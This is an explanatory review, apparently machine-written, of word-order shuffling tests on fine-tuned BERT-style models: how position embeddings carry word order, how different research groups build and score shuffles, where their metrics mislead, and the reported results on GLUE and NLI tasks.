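# Word-order shuffling tests for fine-tuned masked language models, and where they mislead

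## Word order, masked language models and the tasks they are fine-tuned for

In a word-order shuffling test, researchers rearrange the words of a language model's input, adding and removing none, and check whether the model's answer changes. Most of these tests concern masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which developers pretrain on large amounts of text and then train further for a particular task. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested a RoBERTa model that labels pairs of questions from the website Quora as duplicates or not. The model correctly labelled a pair about marijuana and cancer as duplicates, and it gave the same label after the researchers randomly shuffled the words of one question. One of their shuffles turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?"

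Whether we can conclude that the model ignores word order, as it first appears to, depends on several things, starting with how the model receives information about word order.

### How a masked language model takes in a sentence

BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a transformer, a neural network of stacked layers, trained to use the context on both sides of a word. Its input is split into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer words, from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the tokens in the input, to its left and right. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector and 110 million parameters.

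Devlin's team pretrained BERT by hiding words in unlabelled text and training the network to restore them. They picked 15% of the tokens at random. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the procedure with "lunch was delicious". If "delicious" is picked, a special mask symbol replaces it 80% of the time, a random word such as "gasp" replaces it 10% of the time, and it stays unchanged 10% of the time. The model has to predict "delicious" in every case. The procedure includes the last two variants because the mask symbol never occurs when people later use the model for a task. BERT also had to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. RoBERTa's developers dropped that task and, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), trained on roughly ten times more data with larger batches.

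Such encoders do not generate running text, but they take little compute to run. *Bekko Embedding* (Tateno, 2026) lists search, classification and named entity recognition (finding names of people, places and organisations) among their current uses. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) names two others, reward modelling (in which one model scores another's outputs for reinforcement learning) and filtering pretraining data for quality.

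### Position embeddings

A transformer of this kind processes all its tokens at once, and self-attention by itself has no notion of which came first. Order enters through the input vectors. For each token BERT adds up three of them:

input vector = token embedding + segment embedding + position embedding

The token embedding identifies the word or word piece. The segment embedding marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two sentences. The position embedding depends only on the token's slot, from the first to the 512th. The original transformer used fixed position vectors built from sine waves, while BERT and RoBERTa learn theirs during pretraining. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that position embeddings are the only source of order information in these models.

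What happens without them follows from the arithmetic of attention. The weight that one token gives to another comes from the product of two vectors, one computed from each token. Without position embeddings neither vector depends on where its token stands, so a shuffle simply carries each weight along with its pair of tokens. Every token then collects the same mixture as before. The rest of the layer treats each token separately, so the layer's output is the old output in a new order, and the same reasoning applies to the next layer and all those above it. In symbols, let X be a matrix with one token vector per row, P any matrix that reorders the rows, and T the whole network. Then

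T(PX) = P T(X)

According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), the transformer treats a sentence as a multi-set, a collection in which items may repeat but have no order. Without a positional signal, "the dog bit the cat" and "the cat bit the dog" would give "dog" the same output vector, and no classifier on top could label the two sentences differently. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) states as a theorem that a transformer with no positional signal cannot solve any task whose expected loss (average error) differs between a sequence and its reorderings.

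For this reason Ravishankar and colleagues liken the position-less network to a very large bag-of-words model, whose input records which words occur but not their order. A simple bag-of-words classifier adds up evidence word by word, whereas the transformer can still combine words, and so detect that "bit" occurs together with "dog", but it can use only the words' identities to do so.

The argument also requires attention to run in both directions. In models that generate text from left to right, each token attends only to earlier tokens, so reordering the text changes which tokens each one can attend to. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes that researchers have successfully trained such models without position embeddings. BERT and RoBERTa attend in both directions, so they cannot get order information this way.

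With position embeddings, shuffling the words does change the model's input. In the scrambled question above, "cancer" is the third word instead of the eighth, so it has a different input vector. Whether this difference affects the answer depends on the weights in the later layers, which are learned in training.

### Fine-tuning with a classification layer

A pretrained model fills in missing words and has no output for "duplicate". Fine-tuning supplies one. BERT places a special classification token in front of every input and a separator token between two sentences. After the last layer, the vector at the classification token, C, stands for the whole input. The new part is a single layer of weights W, with one row for each of the K possible labels:

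label probabilities = softmax(C Wᵀ)

Softmax turns the K scores into probabilities that add up to one. For the Quora task K is 2, so with BERT-base the new layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million pretrained parameters. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all the parameters, old and new, to raise the probability of the correct label. Fine-tuning took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on one specialised processor for any of their results. Pham and colleagues used the same method, with one added layer and three passes over the training data. Jurafsky and Martin observe that in practice the pretrained weights often change little, and mainly in the last few layers.

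Fine-tuning affects shuffling tests in two ways. First, training rewards only the correct label, so if shared vocabulary is enough to get the training labels right, nothing pushes the model to use word order as well. Second, softmax always distributes its probability over the task's labels, so a classifier whose only labels are "duplicate" and "not duplicate" will return one of them even for a jumble of words.

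### The tasks

Most of the tasks in this literature come from GLUE, a benchmark of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. They recommend SNLI, a separate corpus, as extra training data.

| Task | Input | Required output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability) | A sentence from the linguistics literature | Acceptable English or not | 8,500 |
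| SST-2 (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | A sentence from a film review | Positive or negative | 67,000 |
| QQP (Quora Question Pairs) | Two questions | Same meaning or not | 364,000 |
| MRPC (Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus) | Two sentences from online news | Same meaning or not | 3,700 |
| QNLI (Question-answering NLI) | A question and a sentence from Wikipedia | Sentence contains the answer or not | 105,000 |
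| RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) | A premise and a hypothesis | Entailment or not | 2,500 |
| MNLI (Multi-Genre NLI) | A premise and a hypothesis, from ten kinds of source | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | 393,000 |
| SNLI (Stanford NLI) | A premise and a hypothesis | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | 550,000 |
| STS-B (Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark) | Two sentences | A similarity score up to 5 | 7,000 |

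On STS-B the sources differ about the bottom of the scale: Wang and colleagues give it as 1, Pham and colleagues as 0.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Jurafsky and Martin give an example of each label from MNLI. "I'm confused" entails "Not all of it is very clear to me". "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" contradicts "Tourist Information offices are never of any help". "Jon walked back to the town to the smithy" is neutral towards "Jon traveled back to his hometown". The labels record what a typical reader would conclude, which is a looser standard than logical entailment. RTE merges contradiction and neutral into a single label, "not entailment".

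Wang's team built QNLI from a question-answering dataset by pairing each question with every sentence of its paragraph. They removed the pairs with few words in common so that shared vocabulary would be a less reliable clue.

CoLA differs from the other tasks because its labels concern the form of a sentence, and word order is a large part of English grammar. The other tasks' labels concern meaning, so word order matters only to the extent that it adds information the words alone don't provide.

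### Constituents, subjects and objects

Part of what order contributes is grouping. A constituent is a group of words that behaves as one unit of a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin give the usual kind of evidence: "three parties from Brooklyn" can stand before a verb, as in "three parties from Brooklyn arrive", but "from" on its own cannot. In "the chef chopped the red onion" the grouping looks like this:

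((the chef) (chopped (the red onion)))

In "the chef chopped the red onion", "the red onion" is a constituent, and so is "chopped the red onion", which contains it. "Chopped the" is not a constituent, although the two words are neighbours. Cutting the sentence into two-word blocks gives "the chef", "chopped the" and "red onion", which keeps one noun phrase whole and breaks the other. A rearrangement can therefore preserve either neighbouring words or phrases without preserving the other.

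Word order also marks grammatical roles, which tell a reader who did what to whom. "The chef chopped the onion" and "the onion chopped the chef" contain the same words, and in English a noun's role ultimately depends on its position (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022, *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*). Other languages mark the role on the noun itself. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, compare English with Russian, where the nominative case marks the dog that bites and the accusative marks the cat that it bites. If the two Russian nouns trade places but keep their endings, the dog is still the one biting, whereas the same swap in English reverses the roles. A result about shuffled English therefore may not carry over to a language with case endings.

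English has some grammatical marking besides word order. Pronouns distinguish case ("he" and "him"), and verbs agree with their subjects. In "The cat is chasing two balls", an example from *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy, 2024), "is" agrees only with the singular "cat", and chasing also calls for an animate subject. Scrambling the sentence leaves both clues intact.

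Word meaning often determines the roles too. Whatever the order of "dog", "chew" and "bone", almost anyone would assume that the dog did the chewing. Travellers are more often subjects than maps are, but with the verb "baffled", the map probably baffled the traveller. Mahowald and colleagues use this case to argue that a reader has to consider all three words together. Meaning doesn't help with a reversible sentence, which stays plausible when its participants swap places. "Ray helped Lu" and "Lu helped Ray" are equally likely, and only word order distinguishes them.

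### Order present, order used, order needed

The literature on shuffling moves between three questions that are easy to run together.

Researchers usually test whether a model's internal vectors contain order information by training a small classifier on them, called a probing classifier. Ravishankar and colleagues train a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in a sentence from the words' vectors. They leave the language model's weights unchanged, so the classifier can succeed only if the vectors already contain the answer. Knowing which word came first does not establish which one is the subject. Papadimitriou and colleagues probe for grammatical roles directly, and include sentences with unlikely subjects, such as the murderous onion, because in ordinary sentences the noun alone reveals its role.

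A shuffling test checks whether a fine-tuned model uses word order by changing the order, keeping the words the same and comparing the model's two outputs. By the theorem above, a model cannot use order information it does not contain. However, a classification layer can disregard much of what the vectors below it contain, so the model may have order information and not use it.

Whether a task needs word order depends on its examples and their correct labels, so one can investigate it without running the model under test. Order is needed wherever the words alone don't determine the label. Ravishankar and colleagues discuss the sentence "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the task is to identify "he". Sid and Mark are equally plausible explainers, so a reader without the word order cannot tell who explained the theory to whom, and therefore cannot tell who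 "he" is. The need for order also varies between sentences within a task. Chen and colleagues contrast "Sam throws the rock", where the words are enough to recover the roles, with "Sam beats John", where they are not.

High accuracy on a task reveals little about whether a model uses word order if few of the examples require it. Suppose order decides the label in one example out of twenty, in a task with two equally common labels. A model that ignored word order, guessed on those examples and got the rest right would still score 97.5%. A model can also be sensitive to order when the task doesn't require it. For example, a sentiment classifier might change its answer when a review is scrambled, although the words "thrilling" and "performances" are still there and a human reader would judge the review positive either way.

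The Quora model's unchanged answer is evidence about whether it uses word order on a single pair of questions. The scrambled question still contains "marijuana" and "cancer", and a person reading it might well guess the original and also call the pair a duplicate. In that case the pair can be labeled without word order, and the model could have position information throughout its layers without any of it affecting the label.

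## How shuffle tests are built and scored

One unchanged answer is weak evidence, so researchers shuffle hundreds or thousands of examples and summarise the results in a score. The score depends on how they rearrange the words, which examples they keep and what they count as an unchanged answer. Three groups working at about the same time made different choices on each point, so their scores are hard to compare directly.

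### Rearranging the words

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) required every word to move from its original position. They shuffled the premise and hypothesis of each NLI pair separately and made 100 different shuffles of every pair. Five different words have only 44 arrangements in which every word moves, while six have 265, so the researchers dropped any pair that contained a sentence of fewer than six words. This left 6,655 of the 9,815 pairs in one MNLI test set, but only 3,697 of the 9,842 in the SNLI development set. Their SNLI results therefore describe the longer sentences of that corpus.

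To make an n-gram shuffle, Pham and colleagues cut a sentence at its spaces into blocks of n words, where n is one, two or three, and put the blocks back together in a random order. A 1-gram shuffle moves single words, while a 3-gram shuffle keeps the order inside each run of three. They left the closing punctuation mark where it was and drew a new order only if the result was identical to the original. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, used the same condition and noted that it is weaker than requiring every n-gram to move. The difference is large, because a random shuffle of single words leaves one word in place on average, whatever the length of the sentence, and about 63% of shuffles leave at least one word in place.

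Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, focused more on which words are neighbours than on their positions. One operation sorts the words alphabetically, another reverses them, and a third reshuffles them until none of the original bigrams (ordered pairs of neighbouring words) remains. Gupta et al. also kept the final punctuation at the end.

The table shows the Quora question from the previous section after each operation. The n-gram rows are Pham's examples, and the other rows come from applying the published rules to the same words.

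| Operation | Result | Words still in place (of 8) | Bigrams kept (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer? | 8 | 7 |
| Full shuffle, every word moves (Sinha and colleagues) | give lung How you marijuana cancer can smoking? | 0 | 1 |
| 1-gram shuffle (Pham and colleagues) | marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung? | 1 | 0 |
| 2-gram shuffle (Pham and colleagues) | smoking marijuana lung cancer give you How can? | 2 | 4 |
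| 3-gram shuffle (Pham and colleagues) | lung cancer marijuana give you How can smoking? | 0 | 5 |
| Alphabetical sort (Gupta and colleagues) | can cancer give how lung marijuana smoking you? | 0 | 0 |
| Reversal (Gupta and colleagues) | cancer lung you give marijuana smoking can how? | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffle until no bigram remains (Gupta and colleagues) | lung how marijuana can you smoking cancer give? | 0 | 0 |

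The 3-gram result would pass the rule that every word must move, although five of the seven original bigrams survive in it. The 1-gram result would fail because "can" is still the second word, yet it contains no original bigram. Reversal destroys every bigram but keeps neighbouring words adjacent, so "lung cancer" becomes "cancer lung". Alphabetical sorting doesn't guarantee that every word moves or that every bigram is broken. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, the hypothesis begins "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back", and the sorted version still contains "certain distinctions" and "imperative in".

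They also define CopySort, an operation for tasks with two input texts. It replaces the hypothesis with the premise's words in alphabetical order. This tests whether a model predicts "entailment" whenever the two texts share their vocabulary.

Block shuffles are still used outside this group of papers. For example, *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compares blocks of eight, four, two and one words. It is also easy to overlook whether the shuffle happens before or after the tokenizer splits rare words into pieces. Ravishankar and colleagues found that this choice affects how much order information survives.

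Shuffling operations differ widely, so it helps to measure how much each one changes word order. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, measured this for tests in which two pretrained multilingual models had to fill in one masked word. Their full shuffle changed the position of 90.6% of the words in English sentences. Swapping words with their grammatical dependents (such as a verb with its object) changed 45.5%, and shuffling only content words changed 16.0%. They also fixed the random seeds so that both models received the same scrambles, and cut every condition to the same number of sentences.

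### Choosing the examples

Pham and colleagues shuffled only one sentence in each example: the first sentence in the paraphrase and similarity tasks, the question in QNLI, and the hypothesis in RTE. Gupta and colleagues also altered only one of the two texts, but Sinha and colleagues shuffled both in their main experiments.

For each classification task and model, Pham's group then kept only examples where the text to be altered was a single sentence of more than three tokens, since a shorter one cannot yield a different 3-gram shuffle. Of these, they kept only the examples that the model classified correctly before the words were shuffled. Finally, they removed random examples from the larger class until both classes were the same size.

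For example, the RTE development set, which the model does not see in training, has 277 examples, and 276 passed the first step. The RoBERTa classifier got 199 of those right, 127 labeled "entailment" and 72 labeled "not entailment". Dropping 55 entailment examples left 72 with each label, or 144 in all. Across the tasks, the three steps removed about 34% of the data.

The selection makes the scores simple to interpret. The model starts at 100% accuracy on the selected examples, so its accuracy after shuffling is also its retention, the share of predictions that stay the same. With classes of equal size, a model that guesses will get 50%. But if a model fails on the examples that require word order, the second step removes them before shuffling. RoBERTa got 88% of the entailment examples in RTE right and 55% of the non-entailment examples, so the test covers little more than half of the non-entailment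 group.

The other groups did not filter by correctness. Gupta and colleagues used the whole validation set and compared each new prediction with the model's earlier one, right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues kept the pairs the model got wrong and scored them separately.

### Retention, agreement and confidence

Pham's group call their summary figure the Word-Order Sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

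Here p is the accuracy on the shuffled examples, in percent, and b is the accuracy that guessing would give. If shuffling changes no prediction, p is 100 and s is 0. If accuracy falls to the level of guessing, s is 1. For RTE under 1-gram shuffles, p was 75.69, an average over three models and ten shuffling runs. With two balanced classes b is 50, so

s = (100 − 75.69) / (100 − 50) = 24.31 / 50 ≈ 0.49

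The score falls to 0.36 for 2-gram and 0.30 for 3-gram shuffles of the same task, as expected, since these preserve more of the word order. Dividing by 100 − b adjusts for the number of labels. On ANLI, a harder three-way inference dataset, RoBERTa kept 57.74% of its correct predictions. This gives a sensitivity of 0.63 with b at 33.33, but would give 0.85 on a two-way task.

Gupta and colleagues define agreement as the percentage of all examples whose prediction stays the same after the transformation, whether or not it is correct. If a model wrongly labels a pair neutral and gives the same label after the words are scrambled, the pair counts toward agreement, though Pham's calculation would exclude it. CopySort leaves no original hypothesis to compare with, so for that test Gupta and colleagues count how often the model returns a default label, which is "entailment" for NLI and "paraphrase"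 for question pairs.

Mean confidence is the average probability that the model gives to its chosen label. Because softmax probabilities add up to one, this is always at least 1/N, where N is the number of labels. Gupta's group want a model to be close to that floor on scrambled input, which is one third for NLI. An NLI model can have full agreement with confidence near the floor, if it keeps every label at a probability of 0.34, or no agreement with high confidence, if it switches every label at 0.99.

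### Scores over many shuffles

Sinha and colleagues shuffled each pair 100 times and measured the share of shuffles for which the model predicted the correct ("gold") label. They defined four summary scores based on that share.

- Ω_max is the share of pairs for which at least one shuffle gets the correct label.
- Ω_rand is the share of pairs for which more than a third of the shuffles do.
- P^c is the average share of shuffles that get the correct label, taken over the pairs the model originally got right.
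- P^f is the same average over pairs the model originally got wrong, but only those for which at least one shuffle gets the correct label.

An invented case with four pairs and ten shuffles of each shows how they differ.

| Pair | Model's label on the intact pair | Shuffles given the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | Correct | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | Wrong | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0 of 10 |

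Pairs 1, 2 and 3 each have at least one success, so Ω_max is 0.75. Only pairs 1 and 2 have success rates above one third, so Ω_rand is 0.50. P^c is the average of 0.9 and 0.4, or 0.65. P^f is 0.20, from pair 3 alone; including pair 4 would halve it. The model's accuracy is 50% on the intact pairs and 37.5% over all forty shuffles, so Ω_max is higher than the original accuracy even though average accuracy falls after shuffling.

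### What different readers would score

Whether a score is good or bad depends on how a model should respond to a scrambled sentence, and researchers disagree about that. Sinha's group start from the formal semantics view that a scrambled sentence has no truth conditions, so it can't entail or contradict anything. A sensible reader could then answer "neutral" to every scrambled pair, or could try to make sense of the words, fail and guess. The group contrast both responses with that of a reader who ignores word order and treats the scrambled sentence as if it were the original.

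Gupta and colleagues argue that no label fits a scrambled hypothesis, not even "neutral", because it is no longer a sentence. They expect a reliable model to choose a label at random and with low confidence. Pham and colleagues would prefer the model to reject the input, or to perform at chance if it cannot. They treat the negative label in each two-way task as a way to reject, except in sentiment analysis, where "negative" describes the sentiment. Gupta's group, and later Al-Negheimish and colleagues, gave models a more direct way to reject scrambled input by training them with an additional label, "invalid".

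The next table gives the scores of these readers on a three-way task with balanced classes, assuming each reader labels every intact pair correctly and each pair has 100 shuffles. The guesser picks one of the three labels at random for each shuffle.

| Reader | Retention | s | Ω_max | Ω_rand | P^c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "neutral" to a scramble | 33.3% | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
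| Guesses | 33.3% | 1.0 | about 1.00 | about 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Ignores order | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rejects with an extra label | 0% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The guesser's Ω_max is so high because the chance of missing the correct label 100 times in a row is (2/3)^100, practically zero. Ω_rand is sensitive to the exact threshold. Raising it to 0.34, as Sinha's group do in an appendix, lowers the guesser's value from about 0.48 to about 0.40. The rejecting reader gets an s of 1.5, outside the range from 0 to 1 that Pham's group intended, because a model that never gives an example its original label scores below chance.

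Only Ω_rand gives all four readers different scores, and with the threshold at 0.34 the guesser is not far above the neutral reader (about 0.40 against 0.33). Retention and s are identical for these two readers, although they behave quite differently. Mean confidence would help distinguish them if the guesser's uncertainty shows in its probabilities. Ω_max gives the guesser the same score as the reader that ignores order, although the guesser retains nothing beyond chance and the other reader retains everything. A fifth reader that unscrambled each sentence and then answered correctly would have exactly the same scores as the one that ignores order.

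P^f does not appear in the table because the readers made no mistakes on the intact pairs. If they had, the neutral reader would get 1.0, the maximum, because it could reverse mistakes only on pairs whose correct label is "neutral", and it would reverse those in all 100 shuffles. The guesser would get about 0.33. The reader that ignores order would never reverse a mistake, so strictly it has no pairs to average, and Sinha and colleagues set its value at 0.

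### Where the arithmetic misleads

The averages in s hide which class the retained predictions belong to. With two classes of equal size, p is the mean of the retention on positive examples and the retention on negative ones. For RTE the mean is 75.69%. Suppose the models kept every "not entailment" label. Their retention on the entailment examples must then have been

2 × 75.69 − 100 = 51.38%

so they changed nearly half of the scrambled entailments to "not entailment". Under the view that the negative label is a way to reject, such models reject about half of the scrambles that they could reject, and their unchanged negative labels are no fault either. Now suppose the reverse, that they kept every "entailment" label and 51.38% of the negative ones. Those models never reject a scrambled entailment, and they turn almost half of the other scrambles into entailments. The value of s is 0.49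 in both cases.

Only per-class figures can show whether a model ignored word order or correctly rejected the shuffled examples, and the published RTE score is a single average. On QNLI, Pham and colleagues found that RoBERTa kept its label for 1,776 of 2,500 positive examples in all five shuffles. Retention on the positives was at least 71%, so correct rejection cannot account for most of the unchanged answers. In CoLA, the grammaticality task, the average sensitivity of 0.99 means that accuracy fell almost to 50%, the level expected from guessing. But the models were not guessing, because they labelled most of the shuffled sentences "unacceptable", which is normally the right answer.

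Al-Negheimish and colleagues report something close to a per-class count for CoLA. Of 967 sentences, a standard BERT classifier still classified 185 (19%) as acceptable after a 3-gram shuffle and 114 (12%) after a 2-gram shuffle. Around 70% of the CoLA sentences are acceptable in their original order, so a model that rejected every shuffled sentence would have an accuracy of only about 30% against the original labels. Without the counts, a reader would mistake this good behaviour for failure.

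Ω_max has a different weakness, which is that it rises with the number of attempts. Suppose a model gives the correct label to a scrambled pair only 5% of the time, far less often than a guesser would, and suppose that the 100 shuffles are independent of one another. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

For the same model, Ω_max would be about 0.40 with ten shuffles and 0.05 with one. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Ω_max approaches 1 as the number of shuffles grows. They also point out that finding the successful shuffle requires already knowing the correct label, so nobody could use the method to label new data.

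The independence assumption may overstate Ω_max, because all the shuffles of a pair contain the same words, and a model that relies on a misleading word may be wrong on every one of them. Even so, RoBERTa's Ω_max of 0.987 on MNLI does not by itself show that the model ignores order, since a pure guesser would score slightly higher. P^c is more informative because extra shuffles make it more precise without pushing it upwards. The same is true of plain average accuracy, which *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) measures by evaluating fine-tuned models on 100 sampled single-word shuffles of each example.

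On balanced three-way data, a model that gives every scramble the same label has an Ω_max of about 0.33, because it is right on all the shuffles of one third of the pairs. It needs no information about the correct label to get this score, so the ideal Ω_max is not zero. When Sinha's group trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs, Ω_max fell from 0.984 to 0.328 on the same MNLI test set. They took the remaining distance from zero as room for better methods, but the model had already reached the score of a consistent, uninformed one. If it had picked a label at random for each shuffle, its Ω_max would have stayed near 1, so it probably gave nearly all the shuffles of a pair the same label.

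To score zero with only three labels, a model would have to avoid the correct label on every shuffle of thousands of pairs, which it could hardly do without working out which label was correct. Adding an "invalid" label makes zero attainable. The natural score is then the percentage of shuffled inputs that the model marks as invalid. Al-Negheimish and colleagues report this alongside the percentage of intact inputs marked invalid. Both figures are needed, because a model that marked every input as invalid would score 100% on the first.

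## What fine-tuned models do with shuffled input, and which cues carry the answer

In July 2019 RoBERTa became the first model to beat the human baseline on GLUE, and thirteen more systems did the same over the next eighteen months. The groups that ran the main shuffling tests in 2020 and 2021 wanted to know what these scores measured, and found that the models usually gave the same answer after the words were shuffled. Other researchers then asked whether this was a fault of the models or whether the tasks could be solved from the words alone.

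### Unchanged answers on the GLUE tasks

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a more compact relative of BERT) on six GLUE classification tasks, then shuffled one sentence in each example that a model had got right. On five of the tasks, the models kept 75% to 90% of their predictions under 1-gram shuffles. Gupta and colleagues tested only RoBERTa, on all the validation examples, with a shuffle that preserves none of the original pairs of neighbouring words. The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same.

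| Task | Three models, 1-gram (Pham and colleagues) | Three models, 3-gram (Pham and colleagues) | RoBERTa, 1-gram (Pham and colleagues) | RoBERTa, no bigram left (Gupta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 50.7 | 56.4 | – | – |
| RTE | 75.7 | 85.2 | 80.8 | – |
| QQP | 83.2 | 89.0 | 87.7 | 88.4 |
| MRPC | 83.9 | 89.4 | 83.9 | 80.4 |
| SST-2 | 84.0 | 90.6 | 84.3 | 84.8 |
| QNLI | 89.4 | 95.3 | 91.1 | – |
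| MNLI | – | – | – | 79.4 |
| SNLI | – | – | – | 81.1 |

The two groups' RoBERTa figures differ by less than a point on QQP and SST-2, even though the groups chose their examples differently. The gap is larger on CoLA, the grammar task.

The models also stayed confident on the other five tasks, where the average probability of the chosen label fell by only about two percentage points under 1-gram shuffles. One RoBERTa classifier labelled "the film's performances are thrilling" and three scrambled versions of it positive, each with a probability of 1.00. Pham's team multiplied the models' average accuracy on the five tasks (86.35%) by the lowest retention (75%), and concluded that the models could still predict at least 65% of all the labels with one sentence scrambled. Using the average retention of 83% instead gives 72%. Both figures are well above chance (about 50%), but the models lost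 much of their advantage over chance.

In STS-B, models predict a similarity score instead of a label, so Pham's team measured the rank correlation between the models' scores and the human ones. It fell from 89.67 to 87.80 (out of 100) after a 1-gram shuffle of the first sentence. The distribution of the models' scores was also almost the same before and after shuffling, so the models had not lowered the score of every scrambled pair by the same amount, a change that rank correlation would not detect.

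### Natural language inference

On MNLI, Gupta's RoBERTa model kept its label for 79.1% of the hypotheses when their words were sorted alphabetically, 76.9% when they were reversed and 79.4% when they were shuffled. Labels chosen at random would have matched the originals a third of the time. The model's average confidence was 94.6% across all nine of the group's transformations, some of which delete or replace words, and 98.3% on the intact pairs.

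Gupta's group tested whether models are confident on nonsense because they are poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right. Three standard calibration methods reduced the calibration error on ordinary MNLI pairs from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09, but agreement on the transformations that only reuse existing words fell only slightly, from 82.4% to between 80.4% and 81.9%. None of the methods uses scrambled text, so a model can learn to be suitably unsure about difficult sentences without learning anything about scrambled ones.

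The choice of model also made little difference. The group compared eleven models on MNLI, and their agreement averaged over the nine transformations ranged from 67.1% for BERT-base to 75.8% for ESIM with ELMo vectors. ESIM had the highest agreement even though it is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and might be expected to depend more on order than a transformer. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa had slightly higher agreement than smaller ones.

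Sinha and colleagues trained three transformers and three older networks on MNLI and tested them on 100 shuffles of every pair. RoBERTa-large labeled at least one shuffle correctly for 98.7% of the pairs (Ω_max), compared with 90.6% accuracy on the intact pairs. Random guessing would give a similar Ω_max, so the average share of shuffles labeled correctly is more useful. This average is called P^c for pairs the model originally got right and P^f for pairs it got right only when shuffled.

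| Model | Intact accuracy | Ω_max | P^c | P^f | Accuracy over all shuffles (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6% | 98.7% | 70.7% | 38.3% | 67–68% |
| BART-large | 90.2% | 98.9% | 68.9% | 39.3% | 66% |
| DistilBERT | 80.0% | 96.8% | 77.5% | 34.3% | 68–69% |
| InferSent | 65.8% | 90.4% | 84.2% | 35.9% | 64–68% |
| ConvNet | 63.1% | 92.6% | 77.3% | 34.0% | 59–61% |
| BiLSTM | 66.2% | 92.5% | 80.0% | 35.1% | 62–65% |

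The last column follows from the others. Accuracy over all shuffles equals the intact accuracy times P^c, plus P^f times the share of pairs that the model first got wrong and later got right at least once. That share must lie between Ω_max minus the intact accuracy and 100% minus the intact accuracy. For RoBERTa-large the lower end is

0.906 × 0.707 + (0.987 − 0.906) × 0.383 ≈ 0.67

Shuffling lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy by about 23 points, while InferSent, a recurrent network that predates BERT, was about as accurate on scrambled pairs as on intact ones. RoBERTa was 25 points ahead of InferSent on intact text and at most a few points ahead on scrambled text, so most of its advantage depended on word order. These results suggest that RoBERTa gets about two thirds of MNLI examples right from the words alone and much of the rest by also using their order, which is hard to reconcile with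 the claim that it ignores order.

Sinha's team highlighted these "flipped" pairs, which a model that ignored word order would not produce. But the P^f values, between 34% and 39%, are close to the 33% expected from random guessing, so the flips look much like guesses on pairs the models already found difficult.

Results were similar in Chinese. On the OCNLI dataset, RoBERTa-large had an Ω_max of 98.8% and a P^c of 72.6%. On the first part of the harder ANLI dataset, however, it had an accuracy of 45.6% on intact pairs and a P^c of 39.2%, so most of its originally correct predictions became wrong after shuffling.

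### People and scrambled sentences

People can usually tell that a scrambled sentence is not meaningful. Gupta's group showed crowdworkers 100 examples of each transformation and judged whether each was meaningful by the majority vote of three workers. The workers rejected 94.1% of the sorted sentences, 94.2% of the shuffled ones and 95.6% of the reversed ones, but only 7.8% of the intact sentences.

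In a second experiment, the crowdworkers did the NLI task itself on transformed pairs, after reconstructing the text as well as they could. They chose the correct label for 35% of these pairs and 77% of the intact ones. These figures are weak evidence about shuffling in particular. The 450 transformed pairs included 50 for each of the nine transformations, and only sorting, reversing and shuffling keep the words of the hypothesis. The other six delete or replace words, so the workers often lacked the information they needed.

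An overall score of 35% means about 158 correct answers. If the workers guessed on the 300 other pairs and got 100 right, they got about 58 of the 150 reordered pairs right, or 39%. If they did worse than chance on the other pairs and got, say, only 60 right, their score on the reordered pairs would be 65%. We would need separate figures for each transformation to know which is closer.

Sinha's team tested two NLI experts, one of them a linguist, on 200 shuffled MNLI pairs that RoBERTa had already labelled correctly. One expert got 58% right and the other 38%, while guessing would give 33%. The team concluded that both did much worse than RoBERTa, but selecting the pairs this way guaranteed RoBERTa a score of 100%.

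A fairer comparison uses RoBERTa's averages over all shuffles. Half of the 200 items came from pairs that RoBERTa had got right in their original order and half from pairs it had got wrong. With a P^c of 70.7% and a P^f of 38.3%, RoBERTa would be expected to score about

(70.7 + 38.3) / 2 = 54.5%

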